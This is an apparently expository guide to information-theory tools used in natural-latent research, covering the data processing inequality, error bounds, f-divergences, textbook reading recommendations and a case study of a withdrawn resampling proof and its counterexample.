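If Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X;Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z). Since the last term cannot be negative, I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), which is the data processing inequality. The equality is more useful because it gives the exact loss: processing Y into Z destroys I(X;Y|Z) bits of information about X.

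The hidden coin with two noisy copies shows the connection with natural latents. The copies are independent given the coin Λ, so X1→Λ→X2 is a Markov chain. X1 shares 0.531 bits with the coin and 0.320 bits with the other copy. The 0.211 bits lost are the stochastic redundancy error I(X1;Λ|X2) from before. Whenever mediation is exact, a redundancy error is the information about one observable that is lost in going from the latent to the other observable.

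The proofs by graphs need the inequality for KL divergence. Suppose Y has distribution P or Q, and in both cases the same noisy channel turns Y into Z. The chain rule for KL divergence, applied to the pair in either order, gives

D(P[Y]||Q[Y]) = D(P[Y,Z]||Q[Y,Z])

= D(P[Z]||Q[Z]) + E D(P[Y|Z]||Q[Y|Z])

≥ D(P[Z]||Q[Z])

The first equality holds because Z given Y has the same distribution under P and Q, so it adds nothing to the divergence. Dropping a variable is the special case in which the channel simply forgets part of Y. As a numerical example, a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time have D(P||Q) = 0.737 bits. If someone misreports each flip with probability 1/10, the fair coin still looks fair, the other appears to land heads 82% of the time, and the divergence falls to 0.380 bits. (Strong data processing inequalities, which Polyanskiy and Wu cover, guarantee a minimum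 shrinkage for a given channel.)

Cover and Thomas prove the data processing inequality for mutual information in section 2.8. They use the KL divergence version in chapter 11, where they say in a parenthesis that the proof is the same. Section 4.4, on the second law of thermodynamics, has the book's best example of the inequality in use. It shows that two copies of a Markov chain that start from different distributions never become easier to tell apart.

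### Sufficient statistics, exact and approximate

Processing Y into Z loses no information about X when I(X;Y|Z) = 0. If Z is also a function of Y, it is a *sufficient statistic* of Y for X, which means that once you know Z, knowing the rest of Y doesn't help you reason about X.

The number of heads in 1,000 flips is a sufficient statistic for the coin's bias. Given the number of heads, every order of the flips is equally likely whatever the bias, so the order adds no information about the bias. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the flips carry 4.38 bits of information about the bias. The number of heads keeps all of it, while the median keeps only 0.96 bits.

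The same equation gives a natural definition of approximate sufficiency. Z is sufficient to within δ bits if I(X;Y|Z) ≤ δ. For a summary Z of Y, this loss is also an average KL divergence:

I(X;Y|Z) = E D(P[X|Y]||P[X|Z])

The expression on the right compares what someone with all the data believes about X with what someone with only the summary believes. If a forecaster's loss is log(1/p), where p is the probability they gave to the true value, then δ is the average extra loss from having only the summary.

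Both conditions on a natural latent can be stated in terms of sufficient statistics. A stochastic redundancy error I(X2;Λ|X1) measures how far X1 falls short of being a sufficient statistic of the pair (X1, X2) for the latent. For the gas, a redundancy error of half a bit means that, given one chunk, the other adds half a bit of information about the temperature. If Λ is a function of X1, the mediation error I(X1;X2|Λ) measures how far Λ falls short of being a sufficient statistic of X1 for X2. So an exact deterministic natural latent is a summary of one observable that keeps all its information about the other and can also be computed from the other.

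A loss in bits is an average that depends on the prior probability of each value of X. Suppose a coin's bias is either 0.9, with probability 0.999, or 0.8. A thousand flips would almost always be enough to identify the bias, but their median is nearly certain to be heads in both cases, so it gives almost no information about the bias. Someone who keeps only the median still loses at most 0.011 bits, because the initial uncertainty was only 0.011 bits. If the two biases are equally likely, the loss is almost a full bit. Exact sufficiency for every bias does not depend on the prior, but approximate sufficiency in bits does. Le Cam's version avoids this dependence by setting a standard that every value of the parameter must meet.

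### From low entropy to a good guess

The best guess at Y from X is right with probability at least 2^(−H(Y|X)), as shown earlier, which settles the question that *Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents* leaves open in a footnote. There is a better bound for small errors. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, showed that the best guess is wrong with probability at most

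H(Y|X)/2

with entropy in bits. ("Equivocation" is an older name for conditional entropy.) They were working on pattern recognition, where a machine has to assign an observation to one of several classes and the exact error rate is often impractical to calculate. Alfréd Rényi had already proved a bound twice as large for two classes. Hellman and Raviv credit earlier proofs of the halved bound for more than two classes and add one of their own by induction, which needs nothing beyond chapter 2.

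If, for a fixed value of X, Y has only two possible values, the less likely one with probability p, then the best guess of Y is wrong with probability p. The entropy of Y is a concave function of p that rises from 0 at p = 0 to 1 bit at p = 1/2. It therefore lies on or above the line 2p between those points, so p is at most half the entropy.

For more values, let a be the largest probability and b any other, and treat these two values as one. The merged distribution has one value fewer, and its largest probability is a + b. If the bound holds for it, then

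1 − (a+b) ≤ H(merged)/2

Within the merged pair, the two-value case gives

b ≤ (a+b) H(which of the two)/2

Adding the lines gives 1 − a on the left, the error of the best guess. On the right, the chain rule for entropy combines the two terms into half the entropy of the original distribution. Averaging over the values of X finishes the proof.

If someone guesses the median of the first 1,000 flips after seeing only the second 1,000, this bound limits their error rate to 2.9%. The older bound gave 4%, and the true rate is about 1.8%. For the gas, a redundancy error of 0.06 bits means one chunk gives the wrong rounded temperature at most 3% of the time.

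The bound also turns the main theorem into a statement about translation errors. If Bob knows the value of his latent and makes his best guess at Alice's, he is wrong with probability at most half the theorem's bound, which is

εmed/2 + εred

This is probably the most useful form for someone who wants to know whether two people will mean the same thing by a word.

No smaller multiple of H(Y|X) would be a valid bound. For example, if X determines Y nine times out of ten and otherwise leaves two equally likely values, H(Y|X) is 0.1 bits and the best guess is wrong 5% of the time. Above one bit, the older bound is better. At two bits, Hellman and Raviv's bound is 100%, while the older one is 75%, which is the exact error rate for four equally likely values. *Relations Between Entropy and Error Probability* (Feder and Merhav, 1994) gives the best possible bound at every level of entropy. It matches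 Hellman and Raviv's up to one bit, and above that it is a series of straight lines joining the points for two, three, four and more equally likely values.

### From a good guess to low entropy

The reverse implication is much weaker. If some function of X equals Y 99% of the time, how large can H(Y|X) be? Fano's inequality, in section 2.10, answers this. If Y has M possible values and a guess based on X is wrong with probability p, then

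H(Y|X) ≤ h(p) + p log(M−1)

where h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p.

To prove it, let G be the guess and let W record whether the guess is wrong. Anyone who knows Y and G knows W, so adding W to Y costs nothing:

H(Y|G) = H(W,Y|G) = H(W|G) + H(Y|W,G)

The first term on the right is at most h(p). In the second term, Y is certain when the guess is right. When the guess is wrong, which happens with probability p, Y has M−1 possible values left and entropy at most log(M−1), so the second term is at most p log(M−1). Finally, H(Y|X) ≤ H(Y|G) by the data processing inequality again, because the guess G is a processed version of X.

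With two possible values and an error rate of 1%, the bound is 0.08 bits, so for a yes-or-no latent a good guess does imply low entropy. With 2^1000 values, it is

0.08 + 0.01 × 1000 ≈ 10 bits

Feder and Merhav point out that Fano's bound cannot be improved in general, because some distributions reach it. In one such distribution, X is a string of 1,000 random bits and Y is a copy of X, except that 1% of the time Y is a different string chosen at random.

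If a researcher trains a classifier to predict a latent from each observable, and both classifiers are 99% accurate, the redundancy errors may still be large. If the latent has 2^1000 possible values, each error could be 10 bits, and the theorem's bound on Bob's uncertainty about Alice's latent would then be 20 bits. Whether that matters depends on the use. Twenty bits is only 2% of a 1,000-bit latent, but it is far more than the total information in a small one. For a latent with infinitely many values, Fano's inequality gives no bound.

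In this case the high entropy bound is somewhat misleading, because a good translation still exists. Suppose Alice computes her latent from X1, someone else guesses it from X2, and they agree with probability at least 1 − p. If Bob's latent mediates exactly, their answers are independent once he knows its value. Suppose that, given this value, Alice's answer is i with probability a_i and the other person's is i with probability b_i. They agree with probability

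Σ a_i b_i ≤ max a_i

because the b_i add up to one. The right-hand side is the chance that Bob's best guess at Alice's latent is correct. On average, then, he is wrong with probability at most p, however many values the latent has. For the two batches of coin flips, this gives an error rate of 1.8%, better than the 2.9% that follows from the entropies. When mediation is only approximate, the argument needs an extra term that measures how far the two answers are from independent.

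### What the book does not teach

KL divergence and total variation distance are both f-divergences, a large family whose members all obey the data processing inequality. Cover and Thomas have no section on this family. In section 11.6 they define total variation, which they call "variational distance", and prove one inequality relating it to KL divergence (Pinsker's inequality, Lemma 11.6.1), but they say little about Hellinger or JS divergence.

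Their Markov chains are also exact. In natural-latent proofs, I(X;Z|Y) is usually small but not zero. Part of the theory survives without trouble: the two lines that proved the data processing inequality now give

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y)

The equality case is less robust to approximation, because I(X;Y) − I(X;Z) now equals I(X;Y|Z) − I(X;Z|Y), and the two errors on the right can cancel. If X and Y are the two fair coins from earlier and Z records whether they match, nothing appears to be lost, but I(X;Y|Z) is one bit and Z is far from sufficient. When a chain holds to within ε, comparing I(X;Y) with I(X;Z) can understate the true loss by up to ε.

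Cover and Thomas also avoid measure theory, the general mathematics of probability, except briefly in chapter 16. They treat variables that have either a list of probabilities or a density, which is enough for most of the examples here, but natural latents easily produce other cases. If X1 is a continuous measurement and Λ is a continuous function of it, such as an unrounded average, all the probability for the pair (X1, Λ) lies on a curve or surface. The pair therefore has no joint density, and the formulas in chapter 8 do not apply to it directly. Rounding Λ is one way to avoid this problem, but it has the drawback shown in the gas example.

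### Exercises worth doing

The problems for chapter 2 start on page 43, and the book's website has solutions to some of them. The five exercises below cover the parts of the chapter that natural-latent proofs use most.

1. Show that H(Y|X) = 0 exactly when Y is a function of X, ignoring values of X that have probability zero. This is the exact version of the question in the footnote.
2. A coin's bias is p1 or p2 with equal probability. Show that the number of heads in n flips carries as much information about the bias as the flips themselves. Lecture notes from TTIC, the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, set this one. Then try to find values of p1 and p2 for which the median would do almost as well.
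3. Show that H(X|Z) ≤ H(X|Y) + H(Y|Z). Use it to bound the loss when Alice's latent reaches Carol by way of Bob's.
4. Give Y four possible values and find a distribution for which the best guess is wrong 30% of the time and Fano's inequality is an equality. Then find one with the same error rate and the lowest entropy you can manage.
5. Do Problem 11.10. Let Q be a joint distribution for two variables and Q0 the product of its marginals. Consider the distributions P under which the expected values of −log Q(x), −log Q(y) and −log Q(x,y) are the same as under Q. Show that Q is the one with the smallest D(P||Q0). The problem looks as if it needs calculus, but the non-negativity of KL divergence is enough.

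## Polyanskiy and Wu: what the newer textbook adds

Cover and Thomas give no way to handle variables that have no density, and KL divergence is almost the only measure they offer of how two distributions differ. *Information Theory: From Coding to Learning* by Polyanskiy and Wu (2025) fills both gaps. It also has a short rule for reading independences off a Bayes net and a chapter on how fast noise destroys information. It is the harder book, so chapter 2 of Cover and Thomas is a better starting point for anyone new to the subject.

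### Which chapters

Natural-latent work needs about 75 of the published book's 748 pages. Polyanskiy and Wu's free draft of *Information Theory* (2023) has the same 33 chapters in the same order. The section numbers below refer to the draft. Their lecture notes from an MIT course, *Information Theory* (2016), use a different order, with KL divergence in chapter 1 and strong data processing in section 2.5 instead of chapter 33.

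| Chapter | What to read | Use in natural-latent work | What it presupposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Divergence | 2.1–2.2, 2.4–2.5 | KL divergence for any kind of variable | Jensen's inequality; measure theory for continuous variables |
| 3. Mutual information | 3.1–3.2, 3.4–3.6 | Reading Bayes nets; sufficiency without a prior | Chapter 2 |
| 4. Variational characterizations and continuity of information measures | 4.1–4.3, 4.5, 4.7 | Bounding errors with imperfect models; taking limits | Chapters 2 and 3; some real analysis |
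| 7. f-divergences | 7.1–7.6, 7.8 | Total variation, Hellinger and JS, and how to convert between them | Chapter 2; convex functions |
| 25. Rate distortion: achievability bounds | 25.3 only | The least information a mediating latent can carry | Chapter 3 for the definition, more for the proofs |
| 28. Basics of statistical decision theory | 28.1, 28.3 | Vocabulary for Le Cam | A course in statistics helps |
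| 33. Strong data processing inequality | 33.2–33.3, 33.7 | Rates at which information disappears | Chapters 3 and 7 |

Polyanskiy and Wu suggest three courses based on the book. The introductory and communication courses both leave out chapter 7, which is the main reason to read the book for natural-latent research. The statistical learning course is a closer fit, but it also covers data compression and channel coding.

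### Markov kernels and variables without densities

A Markov kernel assigns to each value of one variable a probability distribution for another. (Technically, the probability of any event must also vary regularly enough with the first variable to have an average.) Applying a function is one example, and adding random noise is another. *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (2015) treats kernels as randomized functions, which is a good way to think of them.

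P[Λ|X1] is a kernel, and so is each P[Yj|parents of Yj] in a Bayes net. For discrete variables we can get P[Λ|X1] by dividing P[X1,Λ] by P[X1], but for a continuous X1 that division is zero over zero. Polyanskiy and Wu avoid this by starting from kernels and quoting a theorem that every joint distribution splits into a distribution for X1 and a kernel from X1 to Λ. The theorem requires the space of values to be reasonably well behaved, as finite sets, lists of real numbers and infinite sequences all are. They also give an example where this requirement fails and two variables are always equal and yet independent.

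KL divergence needs similar treatment. If Q gives zero probability to an event, suppose P does too. Then P has a relative density r with respect to Q, which means that the probability of any event under P is the integral of r over that event under Q. For discrete variables r is just P(x)/Q(x). The general definition is

D(P||Q) = E log r

with the expectation under P, and D(P||Q) is infinite if P allows something that Q rules out.

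This handles the case where the formulas in Cover and Thomas fail. Let X1 be a continuous measurement and Λ an unrounded average computed from it. The pair then has no joint density. The mutual information I(X1;Λ) is infinite, because the pair always lies on a surface that independent draws would almost never hit. The stochastic redundancy error I(X2;Λ|X1) is still zero. It is the divergence of P[X1,X2,Λ] from P[X2]P[X1|X2]P[Λ|X1], and since X1 determines Λ, these are the same distribution and r equals 1 everywhere. Calculating the error from differential entropies would give infinity minus infinity.

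Theorem 4.5 lets a reader skip much of this. It shows that for any two distributions, D(P||Q) is the supremum of the KL divergences between their binned versions, over all ways of sorting the outcomes into finitely many bins. So one can often prove an inequality for discrete variables and then pass to the limit. The theorem also implies that binning X1 and X2 cannot raise a mediation error. Binning Λ can raise it, because we condition on Λ. Rounding the temperature of the gas, for example, raised the mediation error from almost nothing to nearly three bits.

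### Reading independences off a graph

Section 3.4 has the rule that Cover and Thomas lack. Call a variable on a path a *collider* if both of the path's arrows at that variable point into it, as at B in A→B←C. Two variables are *d-connected* given a set S of known variables if some path joins them, ignoring the direction of the arrows, such that

- no non-collider on the path is in S, and
- every collider on the path is in S or has a descendant in S.

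If no such path exists, the two variables are independent given S in every distribution that factors over the graph. If one exists, they are dependent given S in at least one such distribution.

In the main theorem's graph, Λ'←X1←Λ→X2→Λ', the only path between the two copies of Λ' runs through Λ, which is not a collider. Conditioning on Λ blocks this path, so the copies are independent given Λ. In the example of two fair coins and a record of whether they match, the record is a collider. The coins are independent, but conditioning on the record makes them dependent, which is why it raised their mutual information from 0 to 1 bit.

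Polyanskiy and Wu spend one paragraph on the bookkeeping rule and refer readers to Exercises I.26–I.30 for practice. Those exercises are worth doing before using the rule in a proof.

Section 3.5 defines a sufficient statistic by simulation. T is sufficient for an unknown parameter if someone who has T can generate fresh data with the right distribution without knowing the parameter. For example, the number of heads in a series of coin flips is sufficient because one can place that many heads among the flips at random. The definition does not mention a prior. When exact simulation is impossible, Le Cam's deficiency measures how far the simulated distribution is from the right one.

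### Bounds from imperfect models

Chapter 4 is mainly about writing an information quantity as the best value over a set of candidates. Any particular candidate then gives a bound. For mutual information there is one bound from each side:

I(X;Y) ≤ E D(P[Y|X]||Q[Y])

I(X;Y) ≥ E log ( Q[X|Y] / P[X] )

The first bound holds for any distribution Q[Y] and overshoots by exactly D(P[Y]||Q[Y]). The second holds for any prediction Q[X|Y] of X from Y and falls short by the average KL divergence between the true distribution P[X|Y] and Q[X|Y].

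The fair coin and its copy, which is wrong 10% of the time, share 0.531 bits. A researcher who thinks the copy lands heads 60% of the time gets an upper bound of 0.560 bits. One who thinks the copy is right only 80% of the time gets a lower bound of 0.478 bits. Applying both bounds at each value of Λ and averaging gives a range for a mediation error. This is useful when P[X2|X1,Λ] is simple but P[X2|Λ], a mixture of many such distributions, is hard to compute.

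Section 4.1 also contains factorization transfer for the chain X→Y→Z, which has no arrow from X to Z. Polyanskiy and Wu interpret the chain's diagram error, I(X;Z|Y), as the information that flows directly from X to Z.

The sections on continuity matter to anyone trying to prove a theorem by letting the errors go to zero. Suppose X1 and X2 are copies of one fair bit, and let Λn = X1/n. Each Λn determines X1, so its mediation error is zero. But as n grows, Λn approaches the constant 0, which has a mediation error of 1 bit because X1 and X2 still share one bit given a constant. This cannot happen if X1, X2 and Λ take values in fixed finite sets, where conditional mutual information is continuous.

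Section 25.3 covers Wyner's common information, the smallest I(X1,X2;Λ) that any exactly mediating latent can have. A mediating latent must carry at least I(X1;X2) bits, because X1 and X2 share no information except through it. An exact natural latent is as small as a mediating latent can be, because redundancy makes I(X1,X2;Λ) equal to I(X1;Λ), and I(X1;Λ) equal to I(X1;X2).

### f-divergences

Take any convex function f of a positive number with f(1) = 0. The f-divergence of P from Q is

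Df(P||Q) = Σ Q(x) f( P(x)/Q(x) )

If P and Q are equal then every ratio is 1 and the sum is zero. Where Q(x) is zero, the term becomes P(x) times the limit of f(t)/t as t grows. These are the choices of f for the best-known cases:

- KL divergence: f(t) = t log t
- total variation distance: f(t) = |t − 1|/2
- squared Hellinger distance: f(t) = (√t − 1)², which gives H² = Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))²
- JS divergence: f(t) = ½ t log(2t/(t+1)) + ½ log(2/(t+1))

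All f-divergences have the same two basic properties, and both come from one inequality. For positive numbers a1, a2, … with sum a, and b1, b2, … with sum b,

Σ bi f(ai/bi) ≥ b f(a/b)

This is Jensen's inequality, that a convex function's average value is at least its value at the average, with weights bi/b.

**Data processing.** Let a channel turn x into y with probability W(y|x). Fix y, and for each x let the a's be P(x)W(y|x) and the b's Q(x)W(y|x). The factor W(y|x) cancels in each ratio, and the sums are P(y) and Q(y), so

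Σ Q(x)W(y|x) f( P(x)/Q(x) ) ≥ Q(y) f( P(y)/Q(y) )

with the sum over x. Now add up over y. The probabilities W(y|x) sum to one, so the left side becomes the f-divergence before the channel, and the right side is the f-divergence after it.

**Joint convexity.** Mix P1 with P2, and Q1 with Q2, in the same proportions λ and 1−λ. The divergence between the mixtures is at most the same mixture of the two divergences:

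Df(λP1+(1−λ)P2 || λQ1+(1−λ)Q2) ≤ λ Df(P1||Q1) + (1−λ) Df(P2||Q2)

To prove it, fix an outcome x, take λP1(x) and (1−λ)P2(x) as the a's and the corresponding Q terms as the b's, then sum over x.

Neither proof uses a chain rule, unlike the previous section's proof of data processing for KL divergence. Sason (2018) describes another way to prove data processing, which writes an f-divergence as a weighted total, over different priors, of how much a sample helps in guessing whether P or Q produced it. Adding noise to the sample can't help the guesser under any prior, so it can't increase the total. The same representation links f-divergences to Le Cam's deficiency.

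The last column of the table compares a fair coin with a coin that lands heads 90% of the time.

| Measure | Symmetric? | Metric? | Range | Chain rule? | The two coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | No | No | 0 to infinity | Yes | 0.737 or 0.531 bits |
| Total variation | Yes | Yes | 0 to 1 | Only as an upper bound | 0.4 |
| Hellinger distance H | Yes | Yes | 0 to √2 | No, but 1 − H²/2 multiplies over independent variables | 0.460 |
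| JS divergence | Yes | Its square root is | 0 to 1 bit | Yes, with unequal weights in the later terms | 0.147 bits |

A metric obeys the triangle inequality, so a proof can go from P to Q through other distributions and add up the steps. *f-Divergence*, a set of student notes based on the book, lists JS and H² themselves as metrics, but only their square roots are. For example, a coin that always lands heads and a coin that never does have a JS divergence of 1 bit. Each is 0.311 bits from a fair coin, so the two steps through the fair coin add up to 0.623 bits, which is less than 1 and violates the triangle inequality. The square roots of the two steps add up to 1.116, which is more than the square root of the direct divergence, 1. The proof about resampling in the next section depends on taking this square root.

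The JS divergence between P and Q is the mutual information between a fair coin toss and a sample drawn from P or Q, depending on the toss. It therefore cannot exceed one bit, and the chain rule for mutual information applies. After someone sees the first variable, P and Q are no longer equally likely, so the later terms in the chain rule have unequal weights.

The theorems about natural latents use KL divergence because of the chain rule. Both the Frankenstein rule and factorization transfer split a graph's error into exact terms for each variable. Total variation and Hellinger distance have no such split.

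### Pinsker's inequality

An error in bits is hard to interpret on its own. Pinsker's inequality converts it into a limit on how far any probability can move. With KL divergence in bits,

TV(P,Q) ≤ √( D(P||Q) × (ln 2)/2 )

so 0.01 bits allows a total variation of about 0.059. If a graph has a diagram error of 0.01 bits, then replacing the true distribution by the graph's factorization changes the probability of any event by at most 5.9 percentage points. The bound is almost exact here. A fair coin and one that lands heads 55.87% of the time differ by 0.01 bits, and their total variation is 0.0587.

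The proof starts with coins. Let p and q be the two chances of heads, and work in natural logarithms. The claim is that D − 2(p−q)² is never negative. It is zero at q = p, and its derivative with respect to q is

(q−p) ( 1/(q(1−q)) − 4 )

Since q(1−q) is at most 1/4, the second factor is never negative, so the expression falls until q reaches p and rises afterwards. For general P and Q, we choose the event whose probability differs most between them and record only whether it happened. This record has two outcomes, like a coin flip, and by data processing its KL divergence is no larger than the divergence between P and Q.

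Pinsker's inequality supplies the term missing from the earlier argument about good guesses, in which two people name Alice's latent from different observables and agree with probability at least 1 − p. If Bob's latent mediates only to within εmed bits, the two answers are not quite independent once he knows its value. Their chance of agreeing can exceed the independent case by at most their total variation from it, so Bob's best guess at Alice's latent is wrong with probability at most

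p + √( εmed × (ln 2)/2 )

With p = 1% and εmed = 0.01 bits, this is 6.9%. In the bound from entropies, the εmed term was only εmed/2, or 0.5%. But that bound also required a small conditional entropy, which a latent with very many values may not have.

Because of the square root, halving the bound on total variation requires cutting the error in bits by a factor of four. The gas's redundancy error of half a bit allows a total variation of up to 0.42, and above 2.9 bits the bound exceeds 1 and is no longer useful. A different bound, √(1 − 2^(−D)), stays below 1 for any finite D, but at three bits it is already 0.94.

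Rare events need extra care. If D(P||Q) is 0.01 bits, an event with probability one in a million under Q can have probability about one in 870 under P. The event is then about a thousand times more likely, even though this change adds very little to the total variation distance.

No inequality goes the other way in general. Let P be a coin that lands heads 1% of the time and Q one that never does. Their total variation is 0.01 and D(P||Q) is infinite. It does not help to rule out zeros: if Q lands heads with probability 2^(−1000), the total variation is still about 0.01 and the KL divergence is 9.9 bits. A reverse bound does exist when Q gives every outcome at least some probability q:

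D(P||Q) ≤ log(1 + 2TV²/q)

For q = 0.1 and a total variation of 0.01, the bound is 0.003 bits. But over 1,000 coin flips, some sequence must have a probability of 2^(−1000) or less, so the bound is almost useless for large systems. A proof that switches from KL divergence to total variation usually can't switch back.

### Strong data processing

The data processing inequality only guarantees that noise does not add information. Chapter 33 is about channels that are certain to destroy some. For these there is a factor η below 1, which depends only on the channel, such that whenever U→X→Y is a Markov chain and the channel turns X into Y,

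I(U;Y) ≤ η I(U;X)

For a channel that flips a bit with probability δ, the factor is (1−2δ)², which is 0.64 when δ = 0.1. Each step then keeps at most 64% of the information, whatever U is, and ten steps keep at most 0.64^10, or about 1.2%.

The 0.64 comes from weak signals. If X is heads with a probability slightly above or below one half, depending on U, then flipping X with probability 0.1 multiplies the deviation from one half by 0.8. For small deviations, information is proportional to the square of the deviation, and 0.8² is 0.64. Stronger signals lose a larger share of their information. A fair bit sent through the channel repeatedly keeps 53% of its information in the first step, 60% of what is left in the second and 62% in the third. After ten steps, 0.0083 bits remain, while the bound is 0.0115.

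The largest total variation distance between the outputs of any two inputs is a cruder factor, but it is easier to compute for other channels. It is 0.8 for the flipping channel, and it is valid for every f-divergence. *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* extends these results to whole Bayes nets. If each noisy node is open with probability η, the fraction of the information that gets through is at most the probability that an open path exists. For two separate chains of ten flips from the same source, that probability is 2.3%.

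Wentworth had used Markov chains of this kind earlier in the natural abstraction programme. His post *The Telephone Theorem* compares the world to the children's game in which a message picks up errors as it passes down a line of people. M0 might be the state of a toaster and M1, M2, … successive layers of air around it, with each layer depending on the earlier ones only through the layer just before. By the equality behind the data processing inequality, each step loses I(M0;Mn|Mn+1) bits about M0. These losses can't add up to more than I(M0;M1), so if that is finite, they must shrink towards zero. When a loss is exactly zero, P[M0|Mn] equals P[M0|Mn+1], so the same quantity can be computed from either layer and passes between them unchanged. Wentworth calls this a deterministic constraint, and in his theorem such constraints determine what survives at a long distance.

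In a comment titled *Uncharitable Summary*, a reader calls one half of the theorem a tautology and reduces the other half to the observation that information cannot keep being lost. That is a little harsh, since the step from zero loss to a conserved quantity is useful. But the theorem gives no rate, so the post's slogan, "Information Not Perfectly Conserved Is Completely Lost", can mislead. Suppose step n flips a bit with probability 1/(2(n+1)²), which is 1/8 at first, then 1/18, then 1/32. No step conserves the bit perfectly, but the flips become rare so quickly that the information about the original bit never falls below 0.189 bits.

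If every step is the same channel and its factor η is below 1, the information about M0 decays to zero exponentially fast. If each step conserves some quantity perfectly, η is 1 and the strong inequality gives no useful bound until one conditions on that quantity. Suppose each Mn consists of a bit C that never changes and a second bit that flips with probability 0.1 at every step. Given C, M0 and M10 share at most 0.0115 bits, and each of them determines C exactly. So C is a deterministic natural latent for M0 and M10 with an error of at most 0.0115 bits. A natural-latent theorem can use a bound like this, which the limit theorem alone cannot give. For a real gas, with energy in place of C, the hard part would be finding a contraction factor for everything else.

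### Decision theory

Chapter 28 helps mainly as preparation for Le Cam. Statisticians use the word "experiment" for what information theorists call a channel, P[Y|X], where X is the unknown parameter and Y is the data. A decision rule turns the data into an action, and a loss measures how bad the action is for each value of the parameter. The *Bayes risk* is the smallest average loss under a given prior. The *minimax risk* is the smallest loss that a rule can guarantee whatever the parameter is.

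The coin whose bias is 0.9 with probability 0.999, and 0.8 otherwise, shows the difference. Someone who has only the median of 1,000 flips can always guess 0.9 and be wrong 0.1% of the time on average. But that guess is always wrong when the bias is 0.8, and no rule based on the median can guarantee an error rate much below 50% for both biases. Errors in bits are averages, so they behave like the Bayes risk.

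If losses lie between 0 and 1, replacing P with an approximation Q changes the expected loss of any decision rule by at most the total variation TV(P,Q). A KL divergence of 0.01 bits therefore changes the expected loss by at most 0.059. Section 33.7 returns to the comparison of channels. In its first case, one channel's output is a noisier version of another's, which is the exact case of Le Cam's theory.

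### Csiszár and Körner

*Information Theory: Coding Theorems for Discrete Memoryless Systems*, by Csiszár and Körner, is the other classic text that people recommend at this level. Chapter 3, on the formal properties of entropy and mutual information, is only 14 pages long and suits a reader who wants the identities without the applications. Most of the rest is about coding, including over 200 pages on networks with several senders or receivers. Polyanskiy and Wu consider the book more demanding than Cover and Thomas, and consider both books almost entirely limited to discrete variables and Shannon's own measures. For natural latents, it could replace chapter 2 of Cover and Thomas, but not chapters 7 and 33 of Polyanskiy and Wu.

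## Two cases in which small KL errors misled researchers

When a stochastic natural latent satisfies the conditions exactly, a deterministic one also exists, namely the label of the block that the observables fall in. On 21 April 2025, in *$500 Bounty Problem*, Wentworth and Lorell offered a reward for a proof that if a stochastic natural latent satisfies the conditions to within ε, then a deterministic one satisfies them to within a modest multiple of ε.

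Such a proof would connect stochastic natural latents found in data to the cleanest translation theorem, which requires deterministic ones. Stochastic natural latents are fairly easy to look for in a dataset, since one only has to find three variables, each of which mediates between the other two.

### A proof built on resampling

On 22 August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell published *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a two-stage proof with a factor of 9. The first stage replaces the latent with a fresh draw from its conditional distribution given one observable, which makes one redundancy error exactly zero. The second adjusts the new latent until no error can be reduced without increasing another, then merges its values until it is a function of an observable. The second stage works only if one redundancy error is exactly zero, so the proof needs the first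 stage and a bound on how much it can increase the other errors.

A companion post, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, claimed to answer that. Write X for the pair of observables, and let Γ be a fresh draw of the latent given X1. (The post draws given X2, which only swaps the labels.) Four distributions matter:

- P, the original distribution of X and Λ
- Q = P[X]P[Λ|X1], in which the latent depends on X1 alone
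- S = P[X]P[Λ|X2], in which it depends on X2 alone
- R = P[X]Q[Λ|X2], which makes the first change and then the second

The redundancy errors of Λ are D(P||Q) and D(P||S). X and Γ have joint distribution Q, so one of Γ's redundancy errors is zero and the other is D(Q||R). The claim was that D(Q||R) is at most 9ε if D(P||Q) and D(P||S) are each at most ε and every combination of X1 and X2 is possible.

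This is plausible because, if X1 and X2 give nearly the same information about Λ, a draw based on one should look much like a draw based on the other.

### The counterexample

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood were working through the proof for a project with the research group Dovetail. In October 2025 they posted a counterexample in which the new error was more than ten times the larger of the two old errors.

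Two coins are enough to disprove the claim. Let X1 be fair, and let X2 copy it with an error rate of one in a million. If both land heads, Λ is 1 with probability 1/2. In every other case, Λ is 0. Each of Λ's redundancy errors is then 0.50 millionths of a bit, so Γ's error should be at most 9 times that, or 4.5 millionths. It is actually 5.6 millionths, which is 11.2 times Λ's error. With a copying error rate of one in a trillion, the ratio is 21. The ratio rises by about 0.5 each time the error rate halves, so replacing the 9 with a larger constant would not make the claim true.

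Most of the new error comes from one rare event, in which X1 lands heads, X2 lands tails and Γ is 1. When X1 and X2 land this way, Λ is certainly 0, but Γ depends only on X1 and is 1 half the time. Someone who saw only that X2 landed tails would have given Γ = 1 a probability of one in two million. The log-ratio of these two probabilities is about 20 bits. The event happens once in four million trials, so it contributes 5.0 of the 5.6 millionths of a bit.

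Gillen and Harwood's family of examples breaks the claim faster. It has several tiny probabilities, two of them in the ratio r. Wentworth and Lorell calculated that as all of these go to zero with their ratios fixed, the new error divided by the sum of the old ones tends to 5(r+1)/11, which grows without bound as r increases. They tried r = 20 million, with other probabilities near 10^(−90).

In the two-coin example, Λ is not a natural latent because it leaves much of the dependence between the coins unexplained. Numerical tests in the original post had suggested that if mediation were also required, the new error would be no larger than the sum of all three old errors. Gillen and Harwood also had a counterexample to this, in which the new error was 3.39 times the sum and more than 9.7 times the largest old error. Both pairs of researchers had seen cases like these in their numerical searches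 and had at first attributed them to rounding error.

### The faulty step

The withdrawn proof of the resampling claim has three steps.

1. Replace Λ by a version that shows Λ's value with probability z and is otherwise blank. Every error in the claim shrinks by exactly the factor z. A counterexample with large errors would therefore yield one with errors as small as we like, and it is enough to prove the claim for tiny errors.
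2. For tiny errors, replace KL divergence by twice the squared Hellinger distance H² (with natural logarithms).
3. Go from Q to R in three short steps of Hellinger distance. Hellinger distance is a metric, so the whole distance is at most three times the longest step, and squaring gives the 9.

The first and third steps are correct. The second requires the *ratio* of the two probabilities to be close to 1 for every outcome, but step 1 doesn't ensure this because it shrinks both probabilities together and leaves their ratio unchanged.

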